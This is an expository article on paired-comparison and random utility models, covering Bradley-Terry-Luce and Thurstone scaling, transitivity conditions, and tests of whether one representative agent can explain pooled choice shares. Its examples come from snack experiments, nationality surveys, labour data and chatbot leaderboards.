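# Random Utility, Luce-Type Scaling Models, and Tests of Whether One Representative Agent Fits Aggregate Choices

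## Choice shares and the question they leave open

Random choice models describe choosers who do not pick the same option every time. The simplest data for these models come from paired comparisons, in which a person picks one of two options and an analyst counts how often each option wins. Psychologists, economists and compilers of sports ratings use these counts to give each option a score, so that options with higher scores win more often. The counts usually come from many people, and fitting a single set of scores to all of them treats them as one chooser whose picks vary at random. That imaginary chooser may have little in common with the people who made the choices.

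Suppose that 60% of the choices between A and B go to A. Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that two very different populations fit this share. In a wavering population, every person picks A with probability 0.6. In a divided population, 60% of people always pick A and the other 40% always pick B.

The share is the same because pooling takes an average. If person i picks A with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the population's probability of choosing A is the average of the p<sub>i</sub>, and many different sets of p<sub>i</sub> average 0.6. For example, half the people could pick A with probability 0.9 and the other half with 0.3.

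The variance of the answers also can't distinguish these populations if each person answers only once. With a choice of A counted as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every one of them. This is the sum of the average of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>), which measures noise within a person, and the variance of the p<sub>i</sub>, which measures differences between people (heterogeneity). One answer per person is enough to estimate only the total. Separating the two parts requires a second answer from the same people, who must answer afresh each time.

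| Population | Choice of A | Noise within people | Differences between people | Chance of A again after one A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 60% |
| Half pick A with probability 0.9, half with 0.3 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 100% |

### Pairwise data and the single chooser

A full set of pairwise data on n options contains k choices for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The choice share of x over y is the fraction of the k choices between them that went to x. It estimates the choice probability p(x,y), the value the share would approach if k grew without limit. The probability of choosing y instead, p(y,x), is 1 − p(x,y). With 40 choices and a choice probability of 0.6, the share is typically off by about 0.08, so an observed share of 60% could easily come from a pair whose choice probability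 is 0.5.

Real data sets vary considerably in structure. Si reanalyses an experiment by John Clithero in which 31 people chose between 17 snacks, with each person seeing each of the 136 possible pairs once. Si also uses data from a study of how people judge distorted photographs, which has 40 responses for each of 4,800 pairs but no public record of which responses came from the same person. On LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, users see two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry model, one of the standard score models, turns these votes into a ranking. Market researchers compare products in the same way, and in sport a win takes the place of a choice.

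Analysts pool because the alternative is expensive. To estimate one person's choice probability on one pair to within about 0.05 takes around 100 repetitions, and with 17 snacks that means 13,600 choices from each person. Hence the recourse to a representative agent: a single hypothetical chooser, of some stated kind, whose choice probabilities equal the population's pooled ones. (The exact conditions under which such an agent exists are a separate matter.)

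Researchers have substituted a group for a person since the method began. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started with one observer who compares the same pair many times, say two weights, and whose impression of each weight varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone called this Case I. Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each member judges each pair only once. Thurstone recognized that this step also required impressions across the group to follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and thought this assumption safe provided the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices. A few years later Thurstone was less cautious, and *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* mentions showing a pair repeatedly to one subject, or once to a group, as two ways to obtain the same proportion.

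### Why the difference matters

Prediction is the clearest case. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, imagines that each person has an urn of red and black balls, draws one ball at each trial and puts it back. A person's past draws help predict the next one only if the urns differ in their contents, because the draws then help show which urn the person holds. In the table above, someone who has just picked A will pick A again with probability 0.6 in the wavering population and with certainty in the divided one. Heckman adds that a past choice can also predict a later one because it changed the person, as when a year in a job makes the next job easier to get.

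The snack experiment gives some evidence about which picture is nearer the truth. In a separate task, subjects said ten times whether they preferred each snack to the same reference candy bar. Si examined the answers for fruit snacks and M&M's, and 26 of the 31 subjects gave the same answer all ten times for both. Nine of them always preferred the fruit snacks to the reference and the reference to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. A person who chose one answer with probability 0.6 each time would give ten identical answers less than 1% of the time. Some of the consistency may come from subjects remembering and repeating earlier answers, but it is hard to see them as 31 copies of one person whose choices vary at random.

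Goldin (1983), in *Life-Cycle Labor Force Participation of Married Women*, asked the same question about work. If 40% of married women are in the labour force, are they always the same women, or does each woman work 40% of the time? Over forty years at a constant rate, every woman gains 16 years of experience if each works 40% of the time, but if the same women always work, they gain 40 years and the rest gain none. The difference affects wages and the jobs women train for.

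Goldin used work histories that the US Women's Bureau had collected in 1939. Among married women born in the 1890s who were in the labour force that year, 86% had worked at least half of the years since their first job, against 19% of those who were out of it. The truth lay between the extremes, but the women clearly differed in how much they had worked. These differences help explain why the average experience of working wives rose only from about 9 years to 10.5 between 1920 and 1950, even though participation rose substantially. The newcomers had worked so little before that they held the average down.

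For welfare the two populations can call for opposite policies. Say that the option that suits a person is worth 1 to them and the other is worth 0. Suppose first that A suits everybody, and that people pick B 40% of the time by mistake. Free choice then yields 0.6 on average, and a rule that gives everyone A yields 1. In the divided population it is the other way round: free choice yields 1 and the rule yields 0.6. (Calling the wavering a mistake is itself an assumption. If tastes really change from day to day, free choice yields 1 there as well.)

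Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, give the general form. A planner who imposes one option on everyone can achieve at most the highest average utility of any single option, max<sub>i</sub> E[u(i)]. Ideally, each person would get their own best option, and average utility would be E[max<sub>i</sub> u(i)]. The two are equal when everyone has the same preferences, but the imposed option falls short when the best option varies from person to person. In that case, whether free choice beats the imposed option depends on how well people choose for themselves.

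In another of their results, a planner knows that A suits 60% of people and B suits the other 40%, but not which people each option suits or how well they choose. The average value of free choice could then be anything from 0 to 1. Learning that 60% of people choose A narrows the range only to between 0.2 and 1, because the people who choose A need not be the people it suits.

Retirement saving is a practical example. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) modelled enrolment in 401(k) plans, American employers' retirement savings plans. In their model, requiring employees to choose for themselves, with no default, was best when they were strongly inclined to procrastinate and their savings preferences differed widely. Automatic enrolment was better when employees had little financial knowledge.

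Shoppers may differ in what they notice, as well as in their tastes and mistakes. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that the same choice probability function can come from consumers with different preferences or from consumers with different attention, and that the two explanations lead to very different estimates of how much a price rise hurts consumers.

Rankings raise the problem too, even when every pair of options is compared. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers six chatbots, a to f, and two populations of users. In the first, 60% of users rank the chatbots in alphabetical order and 40% in the reverse order. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. Each of the fifteen pairs splits 60 to 40 in both populations, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks the chatbots from a to f both times. If users try the top three, everyone in the second population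 finds their favourite among them, but 40% of the first population gets the three chatbots they like least.

Macroeconomists face a version of this question when they model all the consumers in a country as one agent. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, warns that an agent that matched the consumers' combined choices before a policy change may respond to the change differently than they do. The agent's preferences are also an unreliable guide to what consumers want. Kirman describes an example with two consumers in which the agent makes exactly their combined choices but prefers one situation while both consumers prefer the other.

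### Testing, with a coin

Thurstone intended *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) as a severe test of the pooled method. He gave 239 Chicago undergraduates all 210 pairs of 21 nationalities or races and had them underline the one in each pair they would rather associate with. He deliberately kept the student sample mixed. One score per nationality or race was enough to reproduce the pooled shares with an average gap of 0.03. The gap was widest, at 0.06, for attitudes to Jews. Thurstone noted that 15% of the students were Jewish and that prejudice was common among the others, so opinion of Jews might have had two peaks instead of one.

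A difference of 0.03 could be due to chance, because a share near one half varies by about that much in samples of 239 choices. A statistical test makes this kind of comparison exact, as the example of a coin shows.

A coin is tossed 100 times and lands heads 60 times. The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected count of each is 50. The test statistic is a number that grows as the data move away from the null hypothesis. To compute the chi-squared statistic, a common choice, one squares the difference between the observed and expected counts for each outcome, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. Here that gives 10²/50 + 10²/50 = 4. If the coin is fair, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the critical value at the 5% level. Since 4 is larger, the test rejects the null hypothesis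 at that level. With 59 heads, the statistic would have been 3.24, which is too small to reject it.

The value 3.84 applies to tests with one degree of freedom. Degrees of freedom count the quantities that could vary in the data but that the null hypothesis fixes. In 100 coin tosses, the number of heads determines the number of tails, so only one count is free, and the null hypothesis fixes its expected value. Each number a model has to fit uses up one degree of freedom. Three options compared in pairs give three choice shares that can vary independently. A model with one score per option uses up two degrees of freedom, because only the differences between scores matter, and this leaves one for testing the model.

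Size is how often a test rejects a true hypothesis, and power is how often it rejects a false one. When testing whether a coin is fair with 100 tosses, the true size is 5.7%, slightly above the nominal 5%, because the critical value comes from a large-sample approximation. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the test has a power of 54%. With 400 tosses, the power rises to 98%. Failing to reject a hypothesis in a small sample therefore gives it little support.

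If we replace the tosses with 100 people, drawn at random from a large population, who each choose once between A and B, the number who pick A has the same distribution whether the population is wavering or divided. The test of an even split therefore has the same size and power in both cases, and its result cannot distinguish them.

But the test can go badly wrong when fewer people are asked more often. Suppose ten people choose ten times each, and they come from a population in which half always pick A and half always pick B. The null hypothesis of an even split is true, but unless the sample contains exactly five of each kind, at least 60 of the 100 choices go to one option and the test rejects. This happens 75% of the time, although the test is supposed to reject a true null hypothesis only 5% of the time. The error arises because the formula treats all 100 choices as independent, when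 each person's ten choices are always the same.

Tests can allow for repeated answers. Si simulated one with three options, in which each person answered ten randomly drawn questions. The null hypothesis was that some mixture of people could have produced the choice probabilities, with each person obeying a model in which only one number per option matters. With 500 people and probabilities at the edge of what the hypothesis permits, the test rejected 5.1% of the time, as it should. With each of the three probabilities 0.02 beyond the edge, it rejected 32% of the time for 100 people and 83% for 500. When people repeated their first answer to any question that came back, power with 500 people dropped to 65%, because such repeated answers carry less information.

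Even when a test has the correct size, a rejection can have more than one explanation. Kirman objects that every test of a representative-agent model tests a joint hypothesis, that the theory of behaviour is right and that one agent can represent the whole group. If the data reject this joint hypothesis, the theory may still be true of every person in the sample.

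## Models that give each option one score

These models give each option one score, and the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their two scores. Some models restrict how the probability depends on the scores more than others do, and so rule out more patterns of choice. To test whether a single agent of a given kind fits pooled data, analysts check whether the data satisfy the conditions that the agent's formula imposes on choice probabilities.

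### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

In the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, each option x has a positive score v(x), and

p(x,y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

An option with a score of 6 is chosen over an option with a score of 2 in 75% of comparisons. The odds of choosing x over y, p(x,y)/p(y,x), equal the ratio of their scores, v(x)/v(y), which is three to one in this example. If s(x) is the logarithm of v(x), then p(x,y) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(s(x) − s(y))</sup>). This is the S-shaped logistic curve, and s(x) − s(y) is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds.

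The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, apparently unaware of Zermelo's work. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about menus of any size. In Luce's version, the probability of choosing x from a menu is v(x) divided by the sum of the scores of all options on the menu. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to arrive at the formula. Researchers have applied it to journal citations, wine tasting and university rankings, and more recently to the development of large language models.

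BTL makes a sharp prediction about any three options. Multiply the odds round the cycle from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1, and every score cancels:

(p<sub>12</sub>/p<sub>21</sub>) × (p<sub>23</sub>/p<sub>32</sub>) × (p<sub>31</sub>/p<sub>13</sub>) = (v<sub>1</sub>/v<sub>2</sub>) × (v<sub>2</sub>/v<sub>3</sub>) × (v<sub>3</sub>/v<sub>1</sub>) = 1.

Here p<sub>12</sub> is short for p(1,2). Rearranged, this is the product rule:

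p<sub>12</sub> · p<sub>23</sub> · p<sub>31</sub> = p<sub>21</sub> · p<sub>32</sub> · p<sub>13</sub>.

Equivalently, the log-odds sum to zero around the cycle, and the same cancellation works for cycles of any length. If an agent makes three independent choices, one for each pair, the left side of the rule is the probability that the agent picks 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. A BTL agent can choose in a cycle by chance, but the two directions are equally likely.

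Suppose that p<sub>12</sub> = 2/3 and p<sub>23</sub> = 3/4. The odds are two to one and three to one, so under BTL the odds of 1 over 3 must be six to one, which makes p<sub>13</sub> 6/7, or about 0.857. If p<sub>13</sub> were 0.75 instead, the left side of the product rule would be 0.125 and the right side 0.0625. One cycle would be twice as likely as the other, and no BTL scores could produce the three probabilities.

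Conversely, if the product rule holds for every three options and no choice probability is 0 or 1, BTL scores exist. For any fixed option r, the odds of x against r can serve as the score v(x), because the product rule then makes the odds of x against y equal to v(x)/v(y). With n options, only n − 1 scores are free, so BTL places (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent restrictions on the choice probabilities. For the 17 snacks in Clithero's experiment, there are 120 restrictions.

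Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument that Jech made in 1983 for multiplying odds to compare teams that have never met. Suppose teams 1 and 3 have each played team 2. Jech counts it as a win for 1 over 3 if 1 beat 2 and 2 beat 3, and as a win for 3 over 1 if both results went the other way. He ignores all other combinations. The odds of 1 over 3 are then p<sub>12</sub>p<sub>23</sub>/(p<sub>21</sub>p<sub>32</sub>), which is the odds of 1 over 2 multiplied by the odds of 2 over 3. Jech believed this was the only correct way to compare such teams, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The argument shows that the rule is a natural way to predict a missing comparison, but real choices between 1 and 3 may not follow it.

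### Thurstone's model and other curves

Thurstone reached a very similar model in 1927 by giving a mathematical form to the varying impressions described earlier. Thurstone called a person's response to an option the discriminal process, a deliberately neutral name that left open whether it was "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical". Responses to an option follow a normal distribution around a typical value, and the person picks the option that produces the stronger response. The law of comparative judgment in its complete form is

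s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>12</sub> √(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² − 2rσ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>).

Here s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the typical responses to the two options, σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> measure how much the responses vary, and r is the correlation between them. The number x<sub>12</sub> is the choice share converted to standard deviations of the normal curve, so a share of 50% gives 0 and a share of 75% gives about 0.67.

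The complete law has too many unknowns to estimate from pairwise shares alone. Thurstone therefore defined a series of simpler cases, and used the simplest, Case V, in the study of nationality preferences. Case V assumes that responses to all options vary equally and independently. The square root is then the same for every pair and can serve as the unit of measurement, which gives

p(x,y) = Φ(s(x) − s(y)),

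where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal curve. This is the formula usually meant by "the Thurstone model". The simplification matters, because if the spreads were unequal each option would have two numbers, a typical response and a spread, and one score would no longer be enough.

Both BTL (in logarithms) and Thurstone's Case V feed a score difference through a fixed curve:

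p(x,y) = F(s(x) − s(y)).

F rises with the score difference d, and F(−d) = 1 − F(d), so the probabilities for the two options sum to 1. Models of this form are called Fechnerian, after Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, in the nineteenth century. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, list the logistic, normal and Laplace curves among those researchers have used for F. They also point out that score differences leave out some factors. For instance, a sports team may do better at home than away against the same opponent, and a model with one score per team cannot represent this difference.

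The curve can arise in more than one way. It may come from random shocks to the value of each option, as it did for Thurstone. But Si also describes a model, due to Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, in which the person controls the randomness. Choosing precisely takes effort, so the person picks the probability p that maximizes

p · s(x) + (1 − p) · s(y) − c(p),

where c(p) is the cost of effort. At the best p, the score difference equals the slope of the cost function. If c(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is lowest for a coin flip, the slope is the log-odds of p, and the result is exactly the BTL formula. A good fit of the logistic curve is therefore weak evidence about why choices vary, even for a single person.

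If the curve F is known, every cycle must satisfy a version of the product rule. Let F<sup>−1</sup>(p) be the score difference that produces probability p. Then F<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>12</sub>) + F<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>23</sub>) = F<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>13</sub>). These terms are log-odds for BTL and the values x<sub>12</sub>, x<sub>23</sub> and x<sub>13</sub> for Thurstone.

If the analyst allows any increasing curve, only the order of the probabilities matters. If option 1 beats option 2 more often than option 3 beats option 4, then s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub> is greater than s<sub>3</sub> − s<sub>4</sub>. Adding s<sub>2</sub> − s<sub>3</sub> to both sides gives s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>3</sub> greater than s<sub>2</sub> − s<sub>4</sub>, so option 1 must also beat option 3 more often than option 2 beats option 4.

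This is one case of a general condition called acyclicity. Shuffling the first options among any list of pairs, and likewise the second options, leaves the sum of the score differences unchanged. The shuffle therefore cannot lower one choice probability without raising another. He and Natenzon (2023) explain in *Moderate Utility* that acyclicity is also sufficient when no probability is 0 or 1, meaning that some curve and some set of scores reproduce the choice probabilities.

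### The general one-score model

The widest class drops the score difference and keeps only the two scores:

p(x,y) = F(u(x), u(y)).

F rises with the first score and falls with the second, and F(a,b) = 1 − F(b,a), so two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time. Researchers call this idea simple scalability. David Krantz introduced it in a 1964 dissertation on differences between colours.

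Some choice probabilities fit this model but no Fechnerian one. Suppose four options have p<sub>12</sub> = 0.7, p<sub>23</sub> = 0.6, p<sub>34</sub> = 0.6, p<sub>13</sub> = 0.75, p<sub>24</sub> = 0.8 and p<sub>14</sub> = 0.9. Option 1 does better than option 2 against every opponent, 2 does better than 3, and 3 does better than 4, so one score per option is enough. But 1 beats 2 more often than 3 beats 4, and 1 beats 3 less often than 2 beats 4, and no increasing function of score differences can produce both.

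Even the general model implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least 1/2, then p(x,z) is at least as large as the larger of the two. If both probabilities are at least 1/2, the scores must satisfy u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z). Replacing y with x in the pair (y,z) raises the first score or leaves it the same, so p(x,z) ≥ p(y,z). Replacing y with z in the pair (x,y) lowers the second score or leaves it the same, so p(x,z) ≥ p(x,y).

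He and Natenzon illustrate a violation with Lea and Ryan's study of túngara frogs, which recorded hundreds of choices by females between calls A, B and C, from three males. The females chose B over A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%. A one-score model therefore requires them to choose B over C at least 84% of the time, but they did so in only 69% of trials. If these shares are close to the true probabilities, no assignment of one number to each call can explain them. The females may have had different tastes, or some pairs of calls may have been harder to compare than others.

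Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that, if every pair has a known choice probability, the one-score model is equivalent to the ordinary transitivity condition together with a slightly stricter version. The stricter version says that if p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both above 1/2, then p(x,z) must be greater than the larger of them. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, gives a proof that also covers probabilities of 0 and 1.

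The proof uses one option as a reference and defines each option's score as its probability of beating that reference. This works because, under the strict condition, x beats y at least half the time exactly when x does at least as well as y against any third option. The scores therefore put the options in the same order whichever option is the reference.

The two versions of the condition differ only in borderline cases. Ryan adapts an example with p<sub>12</sub> = p<sub>23</sub> = p<sub>13</sub> = 2/3. Here p<sub>13</sub> is at least as large as the other two probabilities, so the ordinary condition holds. But 1 beats 2 more than half the time, so 1 must have the higher score and should beat 3 more often than 2 does. Since p<sub>13</sub> and p<sub>23</sub> are equal, the one-score model fails. Any increase in p<sub>13</sub>, however small, would satisfy the model, and no finite number of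 choices would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

When some pairs are missing from the data, analysts have to check longer cycles as well as triples. Suppose an analyst observes only four pairs, with p<sub>12</sub> = p<sub>23</sub> = p<sub>34</sub> = p<sub>41</sub> = 0.9. No three of these options have all their pairs observed, so checking strong stochastic transitivity cannot reveal a violation. But a one-score model would need u<sub>1</sub> > u<sub>2</sub> > u<sub>3</sub> > u<sub>4</sub> > u<sub>1</sub>, which is impossible.

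Allowing any F also makes predictions much weaker. In the earlier example, with p<sub>12</sub> = 2/3 and p<sub>23</sub> = 3/4, BTL predicts that p<sub>13</sub> is exactly 6/7. The general one-score model predicts only that it is greater than 3/4. (Models that also let pairs differ in how hard they are to compare predict less still, and correspond to weaker forms of transitivity.)

### What the scores mean

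Published rankings usually print the scores as plain numbers, but different models support different conclusions from them.

| Model | p(x,y) | Condition on choice probabilities | Meaningful features of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | v(x)/(v(x) + v(y)) | Product rule | Ratios |
| Thurstone (Case V) | Φ(s(x) − s(y)) | x<sub>12</sub> + x<sub>23</sub> = x<sub>13</sub> for every three options | Differences |
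| Fechnerian, any curve | F(s(x) − s(y)) | Acyclicity | Order of the scores, and which observed differences are larger |
| General one-score | F(u(x), u(y)) | Strong stochastic transitivity, strict version | Order only |

BTL scores are fixed only up to a common multiplier, because the choice probabilities depend only on the ratios between scores. Scores of 6 and 2, for example, give the same probabilities as 600 and 200. If the scores are written as logarithms, adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chess federations use a logarithmic scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a player 100 points ahead should score about 64%.

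To report scores, an analyst has to fix the scale, for example by making the log scores sum to zero or by setting one reference option to zero. The choice doesn't affect predicted probabilities, but it does affect the stated uncertainty of the scores. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that, among linear constraints of this kind, the zero-sum rule gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. If few people have compared the reference option with anything, its uncertainty enters every other reported score and can make them all look uncertain, even when the other options have been compared with one another thousands of times.

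The ratio of two options' BTL scores gives the odds of people choosing one over the other. If one snack has twice the score of another, people choose it twice as often when offered the two, but it doesn't follow that anyone likes it twice as much. In the divided population described earlier, A's 60% share gives it 1.5 times the score of B. That ratio measures the relative size of the two groups, not how strongly anyone in them feels.

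In the general one-score model, even the distances between scores are arbitrary. Ryan shows that any increasing transformation of the scores, with F adjusted to match, gives the same choice probabilities. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 can therefore describe the same choices as 1, 10 and 1,000. Distances are unreliable here because different comparisons can conflict. For the four options above, p<sub>12</sub> and p<sub>34</sub> imply that option 1 is further ahead of 2 than 3 is of 4, but p<sub>13</sub> and p<sub>24</sub> imply the opposite.

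### Can data settle the choice of curve?

The logistic and normal curves have almost the same shape. If one multiplies the score differences used in the normal curve by about 1.7 before putting them into the logistic curve, the two never differ by more than 0.01. *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) shows that the BTL and Thurstone models belong to one family. In this family, two options score points at random, each at its own average rate, and the first to reach r points wins. This contest gives the BTL model when r = 1 and approaches Thurstone's model as r grows.

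In the example with p<sub>12</sub> = 2/3 and p<sub>23</sub> = 3/4, the two models' predictions for p<sub>13</sub> differ by less than one percentage point. Under BTL, the odds multiply, giving p<sub>13</sub> = 0.857. Under Thurstone's model, the score differences add. Probabilities of 2/3 and 3/4 correspond to differences of 0.431 and 0.674, which sum to 1.105, and Φ(1.105) is about 0.865.

Detecting a difference this small takes more than ten thousand choices. If Thurstone's model is true and p<sub>12</sub> and p<sub>23</sub> are known exactly, an analyst testing the BTL prediction at the 5% level needs about 13,700 independent choices between options 1 and 3 for 80% power. In practice all three probabilities must be estimated, which raises the requirement to about 30,000 choices per pair. Thurstone had 239 for each pair of nationalities, and Clithero's snack experiment had 31.

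The models are easier to tell apart with more lopsided pairs, because the curves differ most, in relative terms, when one option almost always wins. If p<sub>12</sub> and p<sub>23</sub> are both 0.9, BTL predicts that option 3 beats option 1 about 12 times in a thousand, and Thurstone predicts about 5. Around 2,000 choices per pair would be enough to detect this difference. But a few careless answers can distort results this rare. Data on many options also help, since each additional triple provides another comparison between the models.

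Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models are also usually very similar when fitted to real data. The same two curves are standard in regressions with yes-or-no outcomes, where statisticians call them logit and probit. Giles (2016), in *Choosing between logit and probit models*, describes formal tests for deciding between them as "only modestly effective", since they need fairly large samples to have much power. Most analysts therefore choose a curve for convenience, and the logistic is often easier to work with.

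For three options, the choice between the logistic curve (BTL) and the normal curve (Thurstone) makes little difference to a test of fit. When p<sub>12</sub> and p<sub>23</sub> are equal, for example, the two models' predictions for p<sub>13</sub> never differ by more than 0.013. If the pooled share misses the BTL prediction by ten percentage points, switching to the normal curve will not make the model fit.

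## Random utility: choice shares as a distribution over rankings

Random utility models assume that people always choose the option worth most to them at that moment, and that choices vary only because these values vary between occasions or between people. Thurstone's model already worked this way. Economists and market researchers now use random utility to study what people buy and how they travel.

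### Two definitions

The more familiar definition adds chance to a score. Feng, Li and Wang (2015), in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*, write the utility of option i as

U<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>,

where s<sub>i</sub> is a fixed score and ε<sub>i</sub> is a random shock. The shocks to different options may be related in any way, as long as exact ties have probability zero. The chooser picks the option on the menu with the largest utility. If coffee has a score of 2 and tea has a score of 1, the chooser takes tea whenever its shock is more than 1 above coffee's.

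Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, assigned a probability to each possible ranking of the options from best to worst. To make a choice, one draws a ranking according to these probabilities and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. The probability of choosing x over y, p(x,y), is then the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. The paper appeared in a book in 1960, so both dates are in use.

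Scores and shocks always produce such a distribution over rankings. Each joint draw of the options' utilities gives exactly one ranking when the options are sorted from highest to lowest utility, so the distribution of the shocks determines the probability of each ranking. The option with the largest utility on any menu also ranks highest on that menu, so choosing by ranking gives the same choices as choosing by utility.

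Conversely, given any distribution over rankings of n options, we can draw a ranking and give n points to the top option, n − 1 to the next, and so on. These points are random utilities that lead to the same choices, so the two definitions are equivalent if the shocks can have any joint distribution. If the shocks are independent draws from a single distribution, as analysts often assume, p(x,y) depends only on the difference between the scores, which gives one of the Fechnerian models described earlier.

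### One person or many

The same distribution over rankings can describe either one person or a population. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) describes a decision maker who is unsure of her preferences and samples a ranking each time she makes a choice. *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* (Kono, Saito and Sandroni, 2023) starts with a population. If a ranking has a probability of 0.3, this can mean that one person holds it 30% of the time, or that 30% of people hold it all the time.

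Both readings give the same choice shares for every menu. As with the wavering and divided populations, we need several answers from the same person to tell them apart. For example, if a person's choices form a cycle, they can't all come from one fixed ranking, but they can come from a new ranking drawn for each choice, even though each ranking is consistent.

### How Gumbel shocks give the BTL formula

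Shocks that follow a Gumbel distribution lead to exactly the BTL model. This distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and the probability of a shock of at most x is e<sup>−e<sup>−x</sup></sup>. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits the result to Holman and Marley and gives a short proof that treats the choice as a race.

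A Gumbel shock has the same distribution as −ln T, where T is an exponential waiting time, such as the time until the next click of a Geiger counter, with an average of 1. Let option i have the score ln v<sub>i</sub>. Its utility is then

ln v<sub>i</sub> − ln T<sub>i</sub> = ln(v<sub>i</sub>/T<sub>i</sub>),

so the option with the largest utility is the one with the smallest T<sub>i</sub>/v<sub>i</sub>. But T<sub>i</sub>/v<sub>i</sub> is itself an exponential waiting time, for a counter that clicks at an average rate of v<sub>i</sub>. Choosing the best option therefore amounts to giving each option a counter and picking the one that clicks first.

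The density for option i clicking at time t is v<sub>i</sub>e<sup>−v<sub>i</sub>t</sup>, and the probability that option j has not clicked by then is e<sup>−v<sub>j</sub>t</sup>. Multiplying these together for all the options on the menu and adding up over all times gives

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> v<sub>i</sub> e<sup>−(v<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>n</sub>)t</sup> dt = v<sub>i</sub> / (v<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>n</sub>).

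For two options this is the BTL formula, and for more it is Luce's extension to larger menus. (With two options, the race is also Stern's contest in which the first to score one point wins.)

The order in which the counters click gives a full ranking. Take three options with BTL scores of 4, 2 and 1. Option 1 clicks first with probability 4/7. Exponential waiting times have no memory, so the race between options 2 and 3 then starts afresh, and option 2 wins it with probability 2/3. The ranking 1, 2, 3 therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. The other five follow in the same way:

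| Ranking, best to worst | Calculation | Proportion | People out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 | 40 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 | 20 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 | 24 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/7 × 2/3 | 2/21 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/7 × 1/3 | 1/21 | 5 |

Suppose that 105 people hold these rankings permanently. Option 1 ranks above option 2 for 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 of them, so p<sub>12</sub> = 2/3. Option 2 ranks above option 3 for 40 + 24 + 6 = 70, so p<sub>23</sub> = 2/3, and option 1 ranks above option 3 for 40 + 20 + 24 = 84, so p<sub>13</sub> = 4/5. These are exactly the BTL probabilities for scores of 4, 2 and 1. When all three options are on the menu, 60, 30 and 15 people choose them, which also matches Luce's formula. No test that uses only the choice shares could distinguish this population from a single BTL agent, even though no one's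 ranking ever changes.

Many other populations produce the same three pairwise shares. In a group of 15, let eight people have the ranking 1, 2, 3, two have 1, 3, 2, two have 2, 1, 3, and three have 3, 2, 1. The pairwise shares are still 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, but one person in five holds the reverse of the most common ranking, compared with one in 21 before. Offering all three options at once would distinguish the two populations, since two thirds of this group would pick option 1, compared with four sevenths of the earlier one.

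### When the shocks must be Gumbel

An analyst cannot conclude that the shocks are Gumbel just because pairwise choices follow BTL, even if the shocks are known to be independent draws from a single distribution. Yellott explains that such a model agrees with BTL on pairs whenever the difference between two shocks has a logistic distribution, and that other shock distributions also have this property. The simplest is the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, with its long tail on the left. Flipping the signs of both shocks flips the sign of their difference, which leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged because the logistic is symmetric around zero.

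These mirrored shocks produce the same pairwise probabilities as before but different probabilities for larger menus. With scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of choosing option 1 from all three is 64/105, or about 61%, compared with 57% under Luce's formula.

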